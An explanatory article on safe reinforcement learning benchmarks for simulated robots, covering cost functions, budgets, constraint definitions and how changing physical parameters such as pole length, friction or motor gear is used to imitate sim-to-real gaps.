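# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks in simulation: changing physical parameters to imitate real-world deployment

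## Safe reinforcement learning, simulators and the gap to real machines

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a controller by trial and error to do a task while keeping some measured harm below a limit. The controller usually drives a machine such as a legged robot, a small car or a drone. Errors with a real machine can damage it or its surroundings, so researchers do most of the work in simulation. No simulated machine behaves exactly like the real one. To test whether a controller would stay within its limit despite the differences, researchers change the simulator's physical parameters (a longer pole, a weaker motor, less friction) and run the controller again.

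### Reward, cost and budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment in small time steps. At each step it observes the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A controller called the policy maps the agent's observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning suits problems in which judging a behaviour is easier than producing a good one directly.

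The usual small example is the cart-pole, a cart that slides along a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The policy observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then applies a horizontal force to the cart. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) implements two rewards for this machine. Under the traditional one, the policy earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays close to upright.

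That reward contains nothing about the track. If the track has a stop at each end, and hitting a stop damages the cart, the designer has to record the damage separately. The standard formulation for doing this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) It adds a second number at each step, the cost, which records an unsafe outcome. For an episode that ends at step $T$, Ray and colleagues write the problem as

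$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many episodes. The number $d$ is the budget, the largest total cost per episode that counts as safe. For the cart, $c_t$ could be 1 on every step that the cart spends outside a marked stretch of track, and 0 otherwise. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, use a variant with several costs, each with its own budget, and with later steps counting for less than earlier ones.

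The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy reported as "safe" in a results table may still have very unsafe episodes. With a budget of 10, a policy passes if it runs nine episodes at zero cost and then spends 100 steps outside the marked stretch in the tenth, because its average cost is 10. Ray and colleagues list stricter versions: a cap on the probability of a costly episode, a cap on the average over the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate limit for each state. Yuan and colleagues also use a stricter version, writing their constraints as inequalities that should hold at every step.

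Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to handle safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward. First, nobody can work out in advance which size of penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. They also respond to the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function. They argue that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too, and conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over between tasks better than a reward would.

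There is a trade-off between earning reward and keeping cost within budget. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, scaling the results so that PPO, a common algorithm that ignored cost here, had a reward of 1 and an excess over the budget of 1. A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, which rises while cost exceeds the budget, cut the excess to 0.026 but earned a reward of only 0.24. CPO, another constrained algorithm, earned 0.784 of PPO's reward but still had 0.593 of its excess.

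### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have behaved unsafely while it was learning. Ray and colleagues therefore report both the final policy's average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by the number of steps. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at most $d$, the average training episode was within the cost limit. They concede that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behavior can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

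Which of the two figures matters depends on where the agent learns. If it trains entirely in a simulator, a crash during training hurts nobody, and only the finished policy's cost matters for deployment. An agent that learns on the real machine also makes its exploratory mistakes there, so the cost during training matters too. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that real systems have no separate training and evaluation environments, so the agent has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. For this reason, in most of their experiments they score the same policy that they are training.

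Walking robots and racing drones, at least, are still trained in simulation, although Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, mainly because interactions with people are so hard to simulate. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit breakthroughs in locomotion and agile flight to simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. For policies trained this way, the important measure is how much the finished policy violates its safety constraints when it first runs on the real machine.

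### What a simulator computes

Most of the benchmarks discussed here run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. At each step MuJoCo does two things: it computes the acceleration of every joint from the current state and the control, and it then moves the state forward by one short interval. The acceleration comes from the equation of motion in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, here with $b$ for one term to keep $c$ free for cost:

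$$M\dot{v} + b = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

Here $M$ is the inertia of the body and $\dot{v}$ is the joint accelerations. The term $b$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from the body's own rotation, while $\tau$ combines motor forces and passive forces, such as those from springs and dampers. The forces from contacts and other constraints are $f$, which $J^{\top}$ converts to joint coordinates.

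A physical parameter is a number in the simulator that fixes some part of this equation. Lengths and masses affect $M$ and $b$, damping (a joint's resistance to motion) affects $\tau$, and friction affects the contact forces in $f$. Gear scales a motor's command into force or torque, so halving the gear of a simple motor gives the same policy a motor half as strong. According to a comment in Debian's *MjActuator.cs*, a MuJoCo source file, gear also scales the actuator's length and velocity, which changing only the gain would not affect. The nominal simulator has every parameter at its default value, and an altered simulator has one or more parameters changed.

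For the cart and pole the equations are short enough to read. Take a pole of mass $m_p$ and length $2l$, a total mass $m$ for cart and pole together, a push $F$ and no friction. The pole's angular acceleration, rearranged from the form that Yuan and colleagues give, is

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{m g\sin\theta - \left(F + m_p l\,\dot{\theta}^2\sin\theta\right)\cos\theta}{l\left(\tfrac{4}{3}m - m_p\cos^2\theta\right)}$$

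where $\theta$ is the angle from vertical and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. When the pole moves slowly, the term with $\dot{\theta}^2$ is negligible, and $l$ then matters only as a divisor. Doubling the pole's length without changing its mass halves the rate at which gravity tips it over. It also halves the rate at which a given push turns it back.

### How changed physics can break a limit and spare the reward

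When the motion is slow, a given push at a given tilt accelerates the cart equally with either pole, because $l$ cancels out of the cart's equation. But the long pole turns half as fast as the short one, so the cart needs roughly twice as much track to swing it through a given angle.

A policy that learned to balance the short pole while staying just inside the marked stretch may well keep balancing the long pole, since a long pole falls slowly. It would then collect its full reward of 1 per step even as the cart moved past the mark and the cost rose. Policies may differ in whether they do this, but the reward would not reveal it. Where higher reward comes with higher cost, training also tends to push a policy towards its cost budget, because staying well under budget means giving up reward. A small change in the physics is then enough to take the policy over budget.

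*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained two kinds of policy for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and each kind satisfied its constraint in simulation. On the real robot, both lost a comparable amount of reward, but one stayed within its safety budget and the other far exceeded it, so the drop in reward did not show which was unsafe. This does not always happen. In the same study, the unsafe policy for a small remote-controlled race car often overshot its target and lost reward as well.

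### The sim-to-real gap and its stand-ins

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real machine behave. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the reality gap and distinguish it from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the next states that the simulator and the real machine produce from the same state and action. The performance gap is the absolute difference between one policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because a robust policy can earn similar reward in both. Their performance gap counts only reward. Safe reinforcement learning needs the same comparison for cost, but the direction of the difference also matters, because it is not a problem if a policy is safer in reality than in simulation.

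Wrong parameter values are only one source of the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues also list simplifications in the model (such as perfectly rigid bodies and idealized contacts), errors from advancing time in discrete steps, and effects that simulators commonly leave out (such as wear, heat and the drop in a battery's voltage under load). An experimenter can correct a wrong mass by changing it, but no setting of the existing parameters removes a model-form error, which is a mismatch in the equations themselves. For instance, lowering a motor's gear parameter makes it weak all the time, so it can't reproduce the effect of a battery whose voltage drops when the motor is working hardest.

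We therefore need to distinguish between the simulator in which the policy learns, the simulator in which it is tested, and the real machine. If the two simulators are identical, the test measures how well the policy learned. If they differ, the test simulator can stand in for the real machine, and the experiment is a sim-to-sim test. Such a test is convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can repeat the run at will, but the experimenter also chooses the conditions that represent reality.

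The papers' wording tends to hide this. In their paper, As and colleagues use the same symbol for the unknown real environment in the theory and the simulated test environment in the sim-to-sim experiments. They also use the label "sim-to-sim" for both those experiments and the simulated scores of the policies that they later put on real robots. The Real-World RL Suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released with their paper, consists entirely of simulations.

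The commonest defence against the gap acts on the training simulator. Domain randomization means training on many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random from set ranges, in the hope that the real machine resembles some of them. As and colleagues write the constrained version as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \le d$$

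Here $\xi$ is one set of parameter values, $\mu$ is the distribution they are drawn from, and $J_{\xi}$ and $C_{\xi}$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost in the simulator with those values. The constraint again limits an average, now taken over machines as well as episodes. Suppose half the training poles are short, with an expected cost of zero, and half are long, with an expected cost of $1.5d$. The average is $0.75d$, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it exceeds the budget on every long pole. The real machine's parameters may also lie outside the training range. A stricter approach requires the policy to stay within budget under all the dynamics in a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set, but this makes the policy more cautious.

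### The main suites, 2019 to 2023

Safety Gym, released in 2019 by Ray and colleagues at OpenAI, was the first of the relevant benchmark suites. It has three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker), and each must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching things it should avoid. Safety Gym randomizes the layout of every episode so that the agent cannot memorize a route, but it does not change the robot's physics.

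Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks began to vary physical parameters in 2020, with the Real-World RL Suite. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took four machines from the DeepMind Control Suite (a cart and pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid) and added safety constraints, delays, sensor faults and adjustable physical parameters. In 2021, Yuan and colleagues released safe-control-gym, which runs on a different simulator, Bullet, and has fewer machines, a cart and pole and two simplified quadrotor drones. It can randomize masses and lengths, and it supplies the equations of motion in symbolic form so that engineers from classical control can compare their methods with learned policies. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists their own suite and the Real-World RL Suite as varying the inertial parameters, and Safety Gym as varying only the starting state.

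The two 2023 suites extend Safety Gym. GUARD, from Carnegie Mellon University, adds robot arms, drones and walkers, and covers seven tasks and eight kinds of constraint. Zhao and colleagues criticize safe-control-gym for its very simple dynamics. Safety-Gymnasium, from Peking University, replaces a software layer that was no longer maintained after 2021, and adds new robots, camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks and speed limits. Ji and colleagues used it to compare 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Neither team lists changes to physical parameters among its additions. However, GUARD, like Safety Gym, defines each robot in a MuJoCo model file, which an experimenter can edit to make a body heavier or a motor weaker.

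## How the benchmarks define an unsafe outcome in each task

None of the positions, speeds and forces that a simulator computes is a harm in itself, so the designer of a benchmark has to write a rule that turns them into a cost. When a test changes the physics, this rule determines which changes in behaviour show up in the results. Some rules give a cost when the robot touches or enters something it should avoid, and others when a quantity such as a joint's angle or speed leaves an allowed range. Most record only whether the robot broke the rule on each step, not how badly.

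### Objects to avoid

Safety Gym, from Ray and colleagues, defines unsafe behaviour using five kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter, though they exert no force on it. Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects, and the robot should not touch or move them. Pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving ones. In tasks where the robot has to press one highlighted button, pressing any other button counts as unsafe.

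By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The software can keep a separate cost for each kind of object, and can also combine these costs, either by adding them up or by giving 1 if any is above zero. Ray and colleagues used the second method in their experiments, so a robot that pushes a vase while standing in a hazard has a cost of 1 for that step, the same as if it had only stood in the hazard.

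In the PointGoal task, a simple robot that can turn and drive on a flat floor has to reach a series of goals. With the rules for hazards and vases both in force, the cost is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot is within } 0.2 \text{ of a hazard's centre,} \\ 1 & \text{if the robot touches a vase, or a vase moves faster than } 0.05, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Not every standard version of the task applies both rules. Level 1 has hazards and a single vase, but hitting the vase carries no penalty. Level 2 has more of both and penalizes both. The tasks in which the robot pushes a box follow the same pattern, with one pillar at level 1 that the robot can hit without penalty. A policy can therefore hit the vase in every episode of the level 1 task and finish with a cost of zero.

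Lower floor friction would raise the cost from both hazards and vases. A robot that brakes late slides further into a hazard and spends more steps there, so the higher hazard cost reflects worse driving. A knocked vase also slides for longer. If the friction coefficient between vase and floor is $\mu$, the vase decelerates at $\mu g$, so a vase that starts at speed $v$ takes $(v - 0.05)/(\mu g)$ seconds to drop below the threshold. Halving the friction doubles that time and roughly doubles the cost, even if the robot hit the vase exactly as hard as before, so a higher vase cost may reflect only the slippery floor.

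Zhao and colleagues extend these rules in GUARD, while the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium are closer to the constraints of the Real-World RL Suite.

### Limits on the machine's own state

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues define the constraints of the Real-World RL Suite as true-or-false conditions on the machine itself, and the tasks contain no vases or hazards. The machine violates a constraint on any step when its condition is false. Their paper gives the following conditions.

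| Machine | Constraint | Condition for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | `slider_pos` | $x_l < x < x_r$ |
| Cart-pole | `slider_accel` | $\ddot{x} < A_{\max}$ |
| Cart-pole | `balance_velocity` | $\lvert\theta\rvert > \theta_L \;\lor\; \dot{\theta} < \dot{\theta}_V$ |
| Walker | `joint_angle` | $\theta_L < \theta < \theta_U$ |
| Walker | `joint_velocity` | $\max_i \lvert\dot{\theta}_i\rvert < L_{\dot{\theta}}$ |
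| Walker | `dangerous_fall` | $0 < (u_z \cdot x)$ |
| Walker | `torso_upright` | $0 < u_z$ |
| Quadruped | `joint_angle` | $\theta_{L,i} < \theta_i < \theta_{U,i}$ |
| Quadruped | `joint_velocity` | $\max_i \lvert\dot{\theta}_i\rvert < L_{\dot{\theta}}$ |
| Quadruped | `upright` | $0 < u_z$ |
| Quadruped | `foot_force` | $F_{EE} < F_{\max}$ |
| Humanoid | `joint_angle_constraint` | $\theta_{L,i} < \theta_i < \theta_{U,i}$ |
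| Humanoid | `joint_velocity_constraint` | $\max_i \lvert\dot{\theta}_i\rvert < L_{\dot{\theta}}$ |
| Humanoid | `upright_constraint` | $0 < u_z$ |
| Humanoid | `dangerous_fall_constraint` | $F_{head} < F_{\max,1}$ and $F_{torso} < F_{\max,2}$ |
| Humanoid | `foot_force_constraint` | $F_{Foot} < F_{\max,3}$ |

For the cart-pole, $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright. For the other machines, $\theta$ is the joint angles, $F$ is the forces on parts of the body, and $u_z$ is the torso's orientation, which is positive when the torso is upright. The remaining symbols are constants. The paper doesn't give values for them, but the software has defaults that a user can replace.

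The suite's cart-pole task is a swing-up, in which the policy first has to bring the pole up from below. The pole has to move quickly on the way up, so `balance_velocity` limits its speed only near the top and always holds when the pole is far from upright. As printed, `balance_velocity` and `slider_accel` limit motion in only one direction. For example, a cart that brakes violently has a large negative acceleration, which satisfies $\ddot{x} < A_{\max}$. The paper describes limiting acceleration and angular velocity in general, so the intended conditions probably use absolute values, as those for joint velocity do.

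Tasks can use similar names for different unsafe outcomes. A dangerous fall of the humanoid means too much force on its head or torso. For the walker, the condition uses only the torso's orientation and a quantity $x$ that is missing from the listed variables, not force. A method that prevents dangerous falls by the walker therefore solves a different problem from one that prevents them by the humanoid.

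*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the forerunner of the suite's paper, says that safety constraints on physical systems can be static, kinematic, dynamic or a combination of these. In the table, limits on position and joint angle are static, limits on velocity are kinematic, and limits on contact force are dynamic. A change in the physics can increase violations of one constraint and reduce violations of another. For example, lengthening the pole may increase violations of `slider_pos`, because a longer pole needs more track, and reduce violations of `balance_velocity`, because it turns more slowly. If an experimenter tracks only one of these constraints, the choice could determine whether the same policy appears to have become safer or less safe.

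Other benchmarks set different limits. In *Cartpole* from MASA, another software package, the cost is 1 when the pole leans more than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) from upright or the cart is more than 2.4 from the centre, and 0 otherwise. This cost combines failing at the task with leaving the track. The reward already encourages the policy to keep the pole up, so much of the cost repeats information in the reward. The rule would also make no sense for a swing-up task, where the pole starts outside the limit.

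Yuan and colleagues express the constraints in safe-control-gym as symbolic formulas that a control method can use directly. A limit on the cart's position, for instance, could take the form $g(x) = \lvert x\rvert - x_{\max} \le 0$. The size of $g$ is the remaining margin when $g$ is negative and the distance past the limit when $g$ is positive. A benchmark can use the same formula to define a cost that counts unsafe steps, by giving 1 whenever $g > 0$, or a cost that grows with the violation, by giving $\max(0, g)$.

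A benchmark can limit either the machine's actual motion or the policy's commands. Air Hockey Challenge's *Constraints*, the documentation for a benchmark with robot arms, limits the commanded joint positions and velocities. Commanded and actual values may differ little in the nominal simulator, but with a heavier arm or a weaker motor, the joint may lag behind the command or swing past it. The arm could then leave its safe range without violating a limit on commands.

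### The safety coefficient

The Real-World RL Suite has a single setting, the safety coefficient, that controls how strict the constraints are. It ranges from 1, the base constraints, to 0, where the task is probably impossible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on all four machines and counted how often the trained agents violated each constraint. They conclude that lowering the coefficient makes the task harder. They also found that violations cluster within an episode. In the cart-pole task, the agent violates the constraints more often while the cart swings back and forth.

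The agents in this experiment ignored the constraints. Nothing in their reward encouraged them to stay within the limits, so tightening the limits gave them no reason to behave differently. The results therefore show how often ordinary task-solving behaviour exceeds the limits as they tighten, but not how much reward an agent would lose by respecting them or whether it could learn to do so.

Some of the increase in violations is simple geometry. Suppose that the coefficient $s$ multiplies the limit on the cart's position, and that the cart swings back and forth in a sine wave that just reaches the base limit. The fraction of time that it spends outside the tightened limit is

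$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(s).$$

The share of steps in violation is 0 at a coefficient of 1, but 41% at 0.8 and 67% at 0.5. The first small tightening has a large effect because a swinging cart moves slowest at the ends of its path, so it spends much of its time there. A change in the physics can have the same effect even if the limit stays the same. If a longer pole makes the cart swing 25% further, the limit is again at 0.8 of the swing, and violations rise from 0 to 41% of steps. When a policy operates close to its limit, the number of violations can therefore jump without a large change in behaviour.

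In a separate experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did let the constraints influence learning. They fixed the safety coefficient at 0.5 and trained agents on a mixed reward

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\, r_c$$

where $r_b$ is the task's ordinary reward, $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied on that step, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. As they raised $\alpha$, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but too much weight on $r_c$ quickly damaged performance on the task. The cart-pole shows why. If the cart stands still in the middle of the track with the pole hanging down, it satisfies all three constraints, and an agent trained with $\alpha = 1$ has no reason to do anything else. The mixture also treats all constraints as equally important, so for the humanoid a blow to the head weighs no more than a joint slightly out of range. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the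 method naive and use it mainly to illustrate the conflict between the two goals.

### Budgets

The constraint defines what counts as unsafe, and the budget limits how much unsafe behavior a policy is allowed. Ray and colleagues supply cost functions with Safety Gym but leave the budget to the system designer. The Real-World RL Suite reports whether each constraint holds, and its creators counted violations without setting a maximum. Researchers who later use these tasks therefore have to choose a budget, and for the Real-World RL Suite they also have to choose a safety coefficient.

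The two settings depend on each other. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, a budget of 100 allows the machine to be outside its limits for 10% of the time. The swinging cart in the example above would have a total cost of 0 at a coefficient of 1 but about 410 at a coefficient of 0.8, which is over four times the budget. A reader needs to know the constraint, coefficient, budget and episode length to interpret a claim that a policy "stayed within budget".

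Papers also differ in how they add up the cost. Ray and colleagues use the plain total over an episode. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which tests its method on the Real-World RL Suite, place the budget on a discounted total, in which the cost at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do the same. Discounting simplifies the mathematics of episodes with no fixed end, but it gives the budget a different meaning. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 on every step forever adds up to

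$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

so a discounted budget of 100 would permit constant violation. A discounted budget of 10 would be used up by about ten violations at the start of an episode. Yet a policy that behaved perfectly until step 230 and then violated the constraint on every later step would also stay within it. For a robot that wears out or drifts towards the end of its track, the late steps may be the dangerous ones. A plain total counts all steps equally, and the two kinds of budget are not comparable even when the numbers match.

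Queeney and Benosman focus on a single constraint, although their method extends to several. Using one constraint makes the results easier to interpret but leaves the others unchecked. For example, a cart-pole policy trained with only the `slider_pos` constraint can keep the cart in the middle of the track with no constraint on how hard the cart accelerates.

Ray and colleagues defend fixed thresholds by arguing that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a force well below what a joint can bear, but less so for the number of steps spent touching fragile objects, because a robot that breaks five vases is safer than one that breaks ten, even if both are within budget. In such cases the budget reflects how much harm the designer will accept in exchange for reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues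 describe an alternative, the budgeted Markov decision process, in which the agent learns a policy for each possible budget and the user chooses among them after seeing how much reward each one gives up.

Under one of the rules that Ray and colleagues propose for comparing methods, every agent that exceeds the cost budget ranks below every agent that stays within it. With a budget of 10, an agent with an average cost of 10.1 and an excellent reward would rank below an agent with a cost of 9.9 that barely moves. Their summary results also report how far agents exceed the budget. In tests with changed physics, the size of the excess is more informative than a pass or a fail for any policy that training has pushed close to its budget.

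### Counting steps and weighing impacts

In RaceCar, a task with a small simulated car, the cost of hitting an obstacle is the car's kinetic energy at impact, and leaving the arena has a separate cost. Because the collision cost depends on severity, it can rank two policies in the opposite order from a count of collisions.

Counting contact steps and measuring kinetic energy can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a 1 kg car hits a tyre at 2 m/s for one step under one policy, and grazes it at 0.2 m/s for ten steps under another. Counting steps gives a cost of 1 for the crash and 10 for the graze. Kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, gives 2 J for the crash and 0.02 J per step for the graze, or 0.2 J in total if every step of contact counts. Only the crash is within a budget of 5 steps, and only the graze is within a budget of 1 J.

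Most people would prefer the graze, at least if the obstacle were a person's leg. The count is misleading because it measures how long contact lasts, and gentle contact can last a long time. A robot that comes to rest against a pillar receives a cost of 1 on every remaining step of the episode, although it does no further damage. The count also depends on the length of a time step. If the step is halved, the same graze lasts twenty steps and its cost doubles.

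A count can also miss the effects of changed physics. If weaker brakes raise the speed of the crash from 2 m/s to 3 m/s, the energy rises from 2 to 4.5 joules, but the count stays at 1. An experimenter who used the count would conclude that the change had done no harm. A few more light touches would have raised the count, so tests based on counts are better at detecting more frequent contact than harder contact.

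A cost based on kinetic energy doesn't distinguish a tyre from a person, or a head-on collision from a glancing one. It also depends on the car's mass, which is one of the physical parameters an experimenter might change. Doubling the mass doubles the cost of an otherwise identical collision. This is reasonable if the cost is meant to measure damage to the obstacle, since a heavier car does hit harder. But the cost can then exceed the budget even if the policy drives exactly as before, and only a separate record of impact speeds would show that the driving hadn't changed.

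The form of the cost also affects which mathematical results apply. The proofs by Wendl and colleagues assume that the cost is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state or action. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a limit violates this assumption. They nevertheless evaluate their method on tasks from Safety Gym and the Real-World RL Suite, whose constraints are yes-or-no by default. These experiments can still show that the method works, but the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

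### The average episode and the worst one

The standard constraint limits only the average cost, so two policies that satisfy it can carry very different risks, whether the cost is a number of steps or an amount of energy. Suppose the limit is 10. Policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and 200 in the other five. Both average 10, so both satisfy the constraint.

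Two of the stricter constraints that Ray and colleagues list would separate them. The cap on the probability of a costly episode, called a chance constraint, is

$$P\left(\sum_t c_t \ge C\right) \le \delta$$

With $C = 50$ and $\delta = 0.01$, policy A passes and policy B fails, because 5% of policy B's episodes exceed 50. The cap on the average over the worst episodes (the conditional value at risk) also distinguishes them, because the average over the worst 5% is 10 for policy A and 200 for policy B.

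Rare bad episodes are also easy to miss in testing. If an experimenter runs policy B for ten episodes, the probability that none of them is bad is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In most such tests, policy B would therefore appear to have zero cost and look safer than policy A. Averaging over several training runs does not solve this if each run contributes only a few test episodes. Detecting these failures takes many more episodes per policy, which are much easier to run in simulation than on a robot.

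Changing the physics can make the problem worse because it may not affect all episodes equally. A slightly weaker motor may make no difference in most episodes but cause a fall in the few that begin from an awkward position. The average cost then rises a little and may stay under the budget, even though the policy now fails in a new way. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues make a related recommendation for reward, which is to look at the worst outcomes, or at each group of scenarios separately, instead of relying on the overall average.

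None of these measures considers the order of events within an episode. A robot that strikes its head on the first step and then lies still may have a lower total cost than one that slightly exceeds a joint limit throughout a successful walk. Limits that must hold on every step, such as those in safe-control-gym, avoid counting one serious violation as less than many slight ones, but they also forbid brief, harmless violations. A policy may be unable to meet them if the changed physics pushes the machine past a limit before the policy can react.

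### How well the costs represent harm

All of these costs are proxies for the outcome that people want to avoid. A joint-velocity limit, for example, exists because fast motion can damage the machine or whatever it hits, but the damage also depends on mass, length and the manner of the impact. A leg segment modelled as a uniform rod of mass $m$ and length $L$, rotating about one end at angular velocity $\omega$, has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{6}mL^2\omega^2$. If an experimenter doubles the length and leaves the mass alone, the free end moves twice as fast at the same joint velocity, and the energy is four times as high. The leg can then hit much harder without exceeding the joint-velocity limit.

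A force limit can err in the opposite direction. A quadruped standing still on level ground carries about a quarter of its weight on each foot. If its mass doubles, so does the force on each foot, and the robot may violate `foot_force` without any careless movement. Whether this is a real danger depends on how much force the feet can bear, but the suite applies the same limit regardless. An experimenter should therefore check whether the change in physics has altered the meaning of the limit before attributing more violations to the policy.

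The choice of constraints also reflects what a simulator can measure. It provides exact joint angles, speeds and contact forces at every step, but heat in a motor, fatigue in a gear or a bystander's fear would require models that these benchmarks do not contain. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that their constraints are meant to stop the machine from harming itself, and they let users define others. They also point out that operators of real systems often take their safety constraints for granted and never specify them, and that violations are likely to be rare in the logs. A designer who wants to replace the benchmark's limits with better ones may therefore have little information to work from. Some of the existing limits may also be unusable outside simulation. For example, the humanoid's dangerous-fall constraint cannot be checked on a real robot that has no force sensor in its head.

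The main reply to these objections is that a fixed, measurable cost makes methods comparable. When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, papers were using different environments and evaluation procedures, so it was hard to tell which methods were better. A shared suite applies the same rule to every method. Gronauer (2022) ran five algorithms on the 16 environments of Bullet-Safety-Gym and published the results as a baseline. If each team had written its own realistic measure of damage, a low cost might reflect either a good policy or a lenient measure.

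The reply is partly persuasive. A standard cost also suits tests with changed physics, because the same policy faces the same rule before and after the change. If the cost rises sharply and the limit still means the same thing, the policy is behaving differently, even if the cost is a poor measure of harm. However, comparable costs can still rank methods incorrectly, as the car and the tyre show, and they give no reason to think that a cost of 10 is acceptable on a real robot. Researchers could keep the standard cost for comparison and also report how far the machine went past its limit, and in which episodes, because the simulator already computes the position, speed or force before applying the yes-or-no rule.

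## Which physical parameters are changed, and by how much

A test with changed physics alters the machine but keeps the same task and cost function. Its difficulty depends on which parameter the experimenter changes, by how much, how they pick values within the range, and when they pick a new one. Two papers can differ on all four and still describe the resulting test with the same word, such as "medium".

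### The procedure, step by step

The experimenter starts by choosing a parameter. For the Real-World RL Suite, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* lists three or four per machine:

- cart-pole: pole length, pole mass, joint damping and slider damping
- walker: thigh length, torso length, joint damping and contact friction
- quadruped: shin length, torso density, joint damping and contact friction
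- humanoid: joint damping, contact friction and head size

Motor strength is not on the list, so a test with a weaker motor needs another benchmark or an edited model file.

The next choices are a range of values and a rule for sampling from it. The usual rule is uniform sampling, which makes every value in the range equally likely. The range need not be centred on the default value, or even include it.

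The experimenter then hides the parameter's value from the agent. A cart-pole policy, for example, observes positions and velocities but not the pole's length. The Suite can add the status of each safety constraint to the agent's observations, but it has no equivalent option for the changed physical parameters. Hiding the value matches real machines, where, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, nobody directly observes the wear on a motor or joint.

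An agent can still work out a hidden value from the way the machine moves. A policy that remembers the last few steps could estimate the pole's length from how fast it falls. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026), a neural network summarizes recent transitions as a few numbers that describe the current machine, and the policy uses these numbers alongside its ordinary observations. Some changes can't be told apart this way. If a motor with gear $k$ pushes a sliding robot of mass $m$ without resistance, the acceleration is proportional to $k/m$, so doubling both has no effect. An experimenter who draws gear and mass independently will therefore get some altered simulators that behave almost like the nominal one.

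The last choice is when to change the value. In the simplest design, the experimenter trains a policy in the nominal simulator, freezes it, changes the physics once and measures the cost. Other designs draw a new value every episode, or move the value gradually over many episodes. The Suite changes the physics only between episodes, so it doesn't cover a robot that drops its load halfway through a task, or a car that drives onto ice. Han and Feng also assume that the machine does not change after deployment, and leave a sudden change from dry to icy pavement to future work.

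### Uniform and cyclic schedules

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used two schedules in their training experiments. The uniform schedule draws each new value independently from the range. Under the cyclic schedule, the parameter rises by a random amount at each update and returns to the lower limit once it reaches the upper one. They compare the cyclic schedule to equipment that degrades until somebody repairs or replaces it.

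The printed settings give a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the random step in each range, which allows a rough estimate of how fast the simulated wear progresses. If the step is the absolute value of a normal draw, its average size is about $0.8\sigma$. The narrowest pole-length range is 0.2 wide with $\sigma = 0.02$, so a cycle takes about 13 updates. The same calculation gives between 13 and 18 updates for every other range. With an update after each episode, the machine goes from new to worn out and back in under 20 episodes. The experiments also included longer gaps between updates, up to 100 episodes, at which a cycle lasts well over a thousand episodes.

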